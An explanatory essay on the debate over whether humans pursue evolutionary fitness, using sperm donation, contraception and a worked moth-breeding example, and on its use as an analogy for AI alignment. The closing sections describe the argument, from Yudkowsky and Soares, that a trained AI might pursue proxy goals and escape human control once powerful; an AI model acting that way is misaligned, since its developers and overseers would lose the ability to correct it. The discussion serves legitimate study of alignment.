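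Some people refuse to donate because a genetic link matters to them. In the Australian survey, 14% of the women and 8% of the men gave reasons to do with kinship, such as discomfort at the idea of strangers having their genes or raising "their" children. Some would have donated to a relative or a close friend. One woman felt that she ought to be a parent to any child from her eggs, which she could not be as a donor, and another worried that such a child might grow up "without love and protection".

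## What the case is taken to show about selection and human goals

Few men donate sperm, although donation could give them many more descendants, and some writers conclude that natural selection did not give people reproductive success as a goal. The best known of these writers work on the safety of artificial intelligence and see the human case as a warning. Their critics reply that most people want children and have them, so human motives are still fairly close to what selection favoured. The two sides agree on most of the facts, but they often differ on which goal they compare human motives with.

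### Executing adaptations

In 2007 Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote that organisms are best thought of as "adaptation-executers, not fitness-maximizers". He drew on Tooby and Cosmides, who had argued that no mind could pursue fitness in general. His main example was the taste for sugar and fat, which now leads people to eat ice cream even when the extra calories harm them. He compared this to a toaster, whose designer meant it to make toast. The toaster doesn't contain that intention and won't change shape to fit a whole loaf.

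Some readers objected that the contrast between executing adaptations and pursuing fitness is false. Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, pursued good positions just by executing instructions. In the same way, people might pursue fitness by executing their adaptations and go wrong only when new surroundings mislead them. But Deep Blue calculated the value of each position, whereas a woman on the pill hasn't miscalculated how many descendants she will have. She takes the pill because she knows it prevents pregnancy, and if we still describe her as pursuing fitness, we could describe any behavior that way.

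The blogger Scott Alexander illustrates the distinction between acting on an urge and acting deliberately in *Contra Dynomight On Sexy In-Laws* with Ondine's curse, a rare disorder in which people lose the automatic urge to breathe. Healthy people breathe because of this urge, but patients who are awake can breathe deliberately because they know they need oxygen and want to live. Many motives fall between these extremes. Someone can grab a berry because it looks delicious, go to the fridge because they are hungry, or plan a balanced diet to avoid a heart attack.

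Alexander had earlier used his own sex drive as an example of a motive that no longer serves reproduction, and then felt he had to admit that he also wanted children. He didn't think this damaged the argument. He wants children because he likes them and feels a vague moral obligation, and he has no wish to donate to hundreds of sperm banks. On his account, the wish for a child is another proxy, perhaps a little more robust than sexual desire. He leaves open whether it evolved separately, arose as a by-product of the drive to protect children, or spread through culture.

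### The argument from contraception and sperm banks

Nate Soares, the institute's president, defends Yudkowsky's view in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022, posted as So8res). He imagines an offer to replace your enjoyment of scenery and art with reasoning that better served the same evolutionary purposes, such as leading you to safe places with plenty of food. You would remain just as attractive to potential partners. A person who cared only about fitness would accept, but Soares would refuse. He also asks whether parents would feel that almost everything had been lost if their children could live on in silicon, without genomes. He expects that the parents would still love them.

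People might refuse the first offer simply because they distrust anyone who wants to alter their brain. One reader also pointed out that someone who really was pursuing fitness would do well to deny it, since admitting it could put other people off. Hypothetical questions are therefore weak evidence, and the argument is stronger when it relies on what people do:

1. Natural selection favoured people whose behaviour spread their genes.
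2. If spreading their genes had become people's own goal, they would use new ways of doing it once they understood them.
3. People do understand them, but most limit the size of their families and few donate sperm or eggs.
4. Spreading their genes is therefore not most people's goal.

Dynomight's *Indirect lessons from human alignment* sets out a common version of the argument, which relies on falling birth rates rather than sperm donation and concludes that evolution failed. Birth rates are weaker evidence because they depend on many things besides how many descendants people want.

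Yudkowsky and Soares use contraception to make slightly different points. In a 2022 essay, Yudkowsky lists it among the technologies that arrived "in one very fast burst" and broke the old link between human behaviour and fitness. Soares emphasises that people could have used their growing intelligence to work out how to spread their genes, but invented condoms instead.

Yudkowsky and Soares return to the human case in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), the book's main claim is that, by default, people would lose control of any superhuman AI they built. A critical review, *Against "If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies"*, paraphrases the book as saying that evolution tried to make people have many children, but they drifted away from that as they became cleverer. In the paraphrase, a man could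 best increase his fitness by donating sperm and having a lot of unprotected sex, yet most men don't. This treats having many children and maximising inclusive fitness as the same goal, though the conflation may be the reviewer's and not the book's.

### Whether people match what selection favoured

*The curious case of Pretty Good human inner/outer alignment* starts from the same facts and reaches a more optimistic conclusion. People have protected sex and watch pornography, but they also have a robust desire for children. They satisfy that desire without going to extremes, such as having 16 children or donating as much sperm as they can.

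A critic replied that wanting children is only another proxy, and not a very close one. Many parents put enormous effort into one or two children, although having fifteen and losing seven would leave more descendants. Others answered that in the past the eight survivors might have been hungry, unskilled and unable to find partners. That explains well why people did not evolve to have as many babies as possible, but it is less helpful in explaining small families in rich countries today, where nearly all children survive and a third child would rarely ruin the prospects of the first two.

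The writer Kaj Sotala argues that sexual desire was never enough to produce descendants, because a newborn dies without care. He cites research on the Ayoreo, foragers in Bolivia, among whom 54 of 141 births ended in infanticide. The Ache of Paraguay killed about a fifth of their children. Foragers, who have to carry their infants and feed their children for many years, tend to have smaller families than farmers, whose children can work. Sotala concludes that selection gave people separate desires to have sex, to have children and to care for children, along with other desires that compete with these. Someone who has one child or none today is still acting on this mix of desires, but in circumstances that favour the competing ones.

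Infanticide shows that people controlled the size of their families long before modern contraception, but a decision made after the birth is weaker evidence that anyone wanted a child before conceiving. One reader objected that infanticide is a terrible substitute for contraception, since the woman has already endured the strain and danger of pregnancy. Sotala replied that he had not meant to treat the two as equivalent.

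He also cites a survey in which 22% of people neither had nor wanted children, and infers from the other 78% that the drive to have children is still strong. But that 78% must include some parents who had not planned a child, so fewer than 78% wanted one.

### Fitness as a measure of selection

Sotala's more fundamental objection is that selection had no goal that people could have failed to inherit. He argues that fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait. His illustration is an imaginary moth breeder who likes light colours. Colour depends on one gene with a light version, L, and a dark version, D. The breeder starts with 100 moths and lets some of each kind breed.

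| Genes | Moths | Share he breeds | Moths that breed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LL (light) | 36 | 100% | 36 |
| LD (in between) | 48 | 75% | 36 |
| DD (dark) | 16 | 50% | 8 |

Suppose that each breeding moth contributes 100 eggs or sperm, each with one copy of the gene. The LL moths pass on 3,600 copies of L, and the LD moths pass on 1,800 copies of each version. The original moths had 120 copies of L between them, so

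fitness of L = (3,600 + 1,800) ÷ 120 = 45

They had 80 copies of D, and the DD moths pass on 800, so

fitness of D = (800 + 1,800) ÷ 80 = 32.5

The share of L rises from 60% to 67.5%. The figures 45 and 32.5 reflect how much the breeder favoured light moths. He wanted light moths and was not trying to raise anything's fitness. If he had preferred dark ones, D's fitness would have been higher.

Sotala thinks the same is true of natural selection. Dark peppered moths became common in England when soot blackened the towns, and light ones returned when the air cleared. Selection favoured particular colours at particular times, and in humans it favoured particular traits, such as caring for one's offspring, which people still have. On this view, people lack a general wish for fitness because selection never favoured one.

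A reader replied that the breeder, unlike nature, chooses a colour first, and his choice determines which genes are fit. In the wild, birds eat the moths they can see, so selection favours whichever colour helps a moth survive and reproduce. This explains why the colour changed in one direction and then the other, and it makes survival and reproduction a better description of what selection favours than either colour.

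The reply describes selection persuasively, but it doesn't show that Sotala is wrong about people. He and Soares agree that people lack a general goal of spreading their genes. In the discussion, Sotala also accepted that a motive can continue after its consequences have changed. He rejects the stronger claim that human behaviour no longer matches what selection favoured at all.

### People who pursue descendants deliberately

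In the discussion of Soares's post, Shoshannah Tekofsky argued that some people do maximise their fitness. She cited people she knew who chose partners for their health and their qualities as parents, and who gave up careers that would have interfered with a family. She also said that during her first pregnancy she began to feel like part of an organism that stretched across generations, and to put its survival above her own.

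She later withdrew the claim and added *Deprecated* to the title of her essay. She explained that she had been using "optimizer" in its everyday sense, which includes a student who spends every waking hour on her grades except for one evening a week with her boyfriend. Soares meant only someone who would give up that evening too.

One reply to Tekofsky explains why a powerful devotion to one's children differs from a goal of inclusive fitness. A woman with that goal would have cared about her relatives in the same way before she was pregnant. Her relatedness is one eighth to a cousin and one half to her own child, so, other things being equal, a cousin's survival should matter to her a quarter as much as her child's. Tekofsky described something that began with a pregnancy and centred on her own line, which looks much more like parental attachment.

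Fertility doctors who secretly used their own sperm to treat patients are a harder case, because some had many children this way. But as another reader pointed out, these doctors were well paid and don't appear to have spent their money on surrogates or bribed colleagues to use their sperm. Some may have wanted many descendants, but they didn't use every means they had.

Soares's supporters think sperm donation settles the question. One of them estimated that a typical man forgoes a fitness gain of more than 10,000% by not donating, which for a father of two would mean over 200 more children. That figure is far too high for most men. Even on a generous estimate, the average applicant to a sperm bank gains only about half a child. For a father of two, that would still raise the number of his children by about a quarter, which is a very large increase by the standards of natural selection.

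Women could also have far more genetic children than they do. Ben Pace, commenting on Soares's post, suggested that many women could have 50 to 100 if other women carried their embryos. Tekofsky replied that anyone who tried this would face widespread condemnation, which might also harm the children. Her objection is reasonable for a woman with 100 surrogates, but a rich woman could hire two or three, and very few do so just to have a larger family.

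Sotala answers that there were no sperm banks in the environments where humans evolved, so selection could not have favoured donating to them. This explains why men have no urge to donate, but a man who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate without one. Sotala's answer therefore supports Soares's claim that people don't have this goal.

### How the verdict changes with the goal

A couple might have sex for thirty years, use contraception for most of that time, and raise two healthy children. Neither of them ever thinks of donating eggs or sperm. Whether their motives match what selection favoured depends on which goal we compare them with.

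| Goal | How the couple did | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | Had it for thirty years | Close |
| Children to raise | Had two and cared for them | Close |
| As many surviving children as possible | Stopped at two when they could have had more | Poor |
| As many copies of their genes as possible, relative to other people's | Had two children and ignored donation | Very poor |

If the goal was sex, contraception counts as a success, since it let people have sex without worrying about pregnancy. If the goal was to have children to raise, it also helped, by letting people choose when to start and stop having them. It looks like a failure only if people were supposed to have as many children as they could. By the strictest standard, even a couple with ten children would fall short if they never considered donating sperm or eggs.

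Much of the disagreement comes from switching between these goals. Soares is right that people don't maximise their fitness, but this doesn't show that selection gave them only a desire for sex. His critics correctly observe that most people want children, which doesn't show that people want as many descendants as possible. Robert Wright's view that people evolved to love sex and then the resulting babies is a claim about the second goal in the table, and evidence from sperm banks doesn't help test it.

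In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, Jacob Cannell proposes another standard, the population of the whole species. He calculates that humans have done over 10,000 times as well as a typical species of great ape. In his view, it doesn't matter that many people have no children, as long as the species flourishes. He also thinks that some people consciously pursue descendants, as the nobility did with its talk of bloodlines, and that these people's genes would spread if everyone else stopped reproducing.

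His critics reply that selection favours genes that become more common relative to their alternatives, whether or not the population grows. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people without a certain gene have one surviving child each when nobody carries it. Carriers always have 10% more children than non-carriers, but they also harm everyone around them, so that once the whole population carries the gene, everybody has 30% fewer children than they otherwise would. Each person then has

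1.1 × 0.7 = 0.77

surviving children. The gene spreads to everyone because its carriers always do better than their neighbours, and the population then shrinks by almost a quarter in each generation. Cannell answers that selection also acts on larger groups, so groups that destroy themselves in this way disappear. That can happen, but his critics think that most selection takes place between individuals.

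Even if Cannell is right about selection, a large population is poor evidence of what its members want. One commenter, who defended total body mass as a measure of success, noted that only cattle surpass humans on it, because people breed them for food. That doesn't show cattle care about having descendants. The human population has also grown because farming produced more food and medicine kept more children alive. Both would have increased our numbers whatever people's reasons for having children.

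In *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (2023), a dialogue on the same dispute, Cannell argues that it is normal for individuals to fail to reproduce, since in many species only a tiny fraction ever do. But a man who knows about sperm banks and isn't interested has turned down a chance to reproduce, unlike an animal that dies young or never finds a mate, and his choice reveals something about what he wants.

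### The comparison with AI

These writers care about the human case because companies also produce AI systems by repeatedly adjusting them and keeping the changes that improve performance. Soares argues that an AI trained to pursue good outcomes might instead pursue things that used to go along with them, as people do with fitness. The results could be disastrous once the AI was powerful enough to choose among many more options. A commenter on *Evolution's selection target depends on your weighting* calls the human case an "intuition pump", an example that makes an idea easier to grasp.

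The main objection comes from the AI researcher Quintin Pope, who argues in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* that what happened to humans had causes specific to evolution. In a comment on Soares's post, he applies this argument to goals, saying that selection could change only the genes that build the brain and its reward system, while people formed their values during their own lives. Our ancestors also had no concept of inclusive fitness, so selection could not have favoured brains that came to value it. Training an AI, by contrast, directly adjusts the system that will have the goals, and that system will probably have a concept of human values.

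James Payor replied that training also keeps whatever small changes improve a system's results, regardless of how the system achieves them. He doubted that our ancestors lacked the relevant concept, since they could think about having many descendants or a powerful family. Pope answered that such ideas are related to inclusive fitness but not the same, and that people are more likely to value them than fitness itself.
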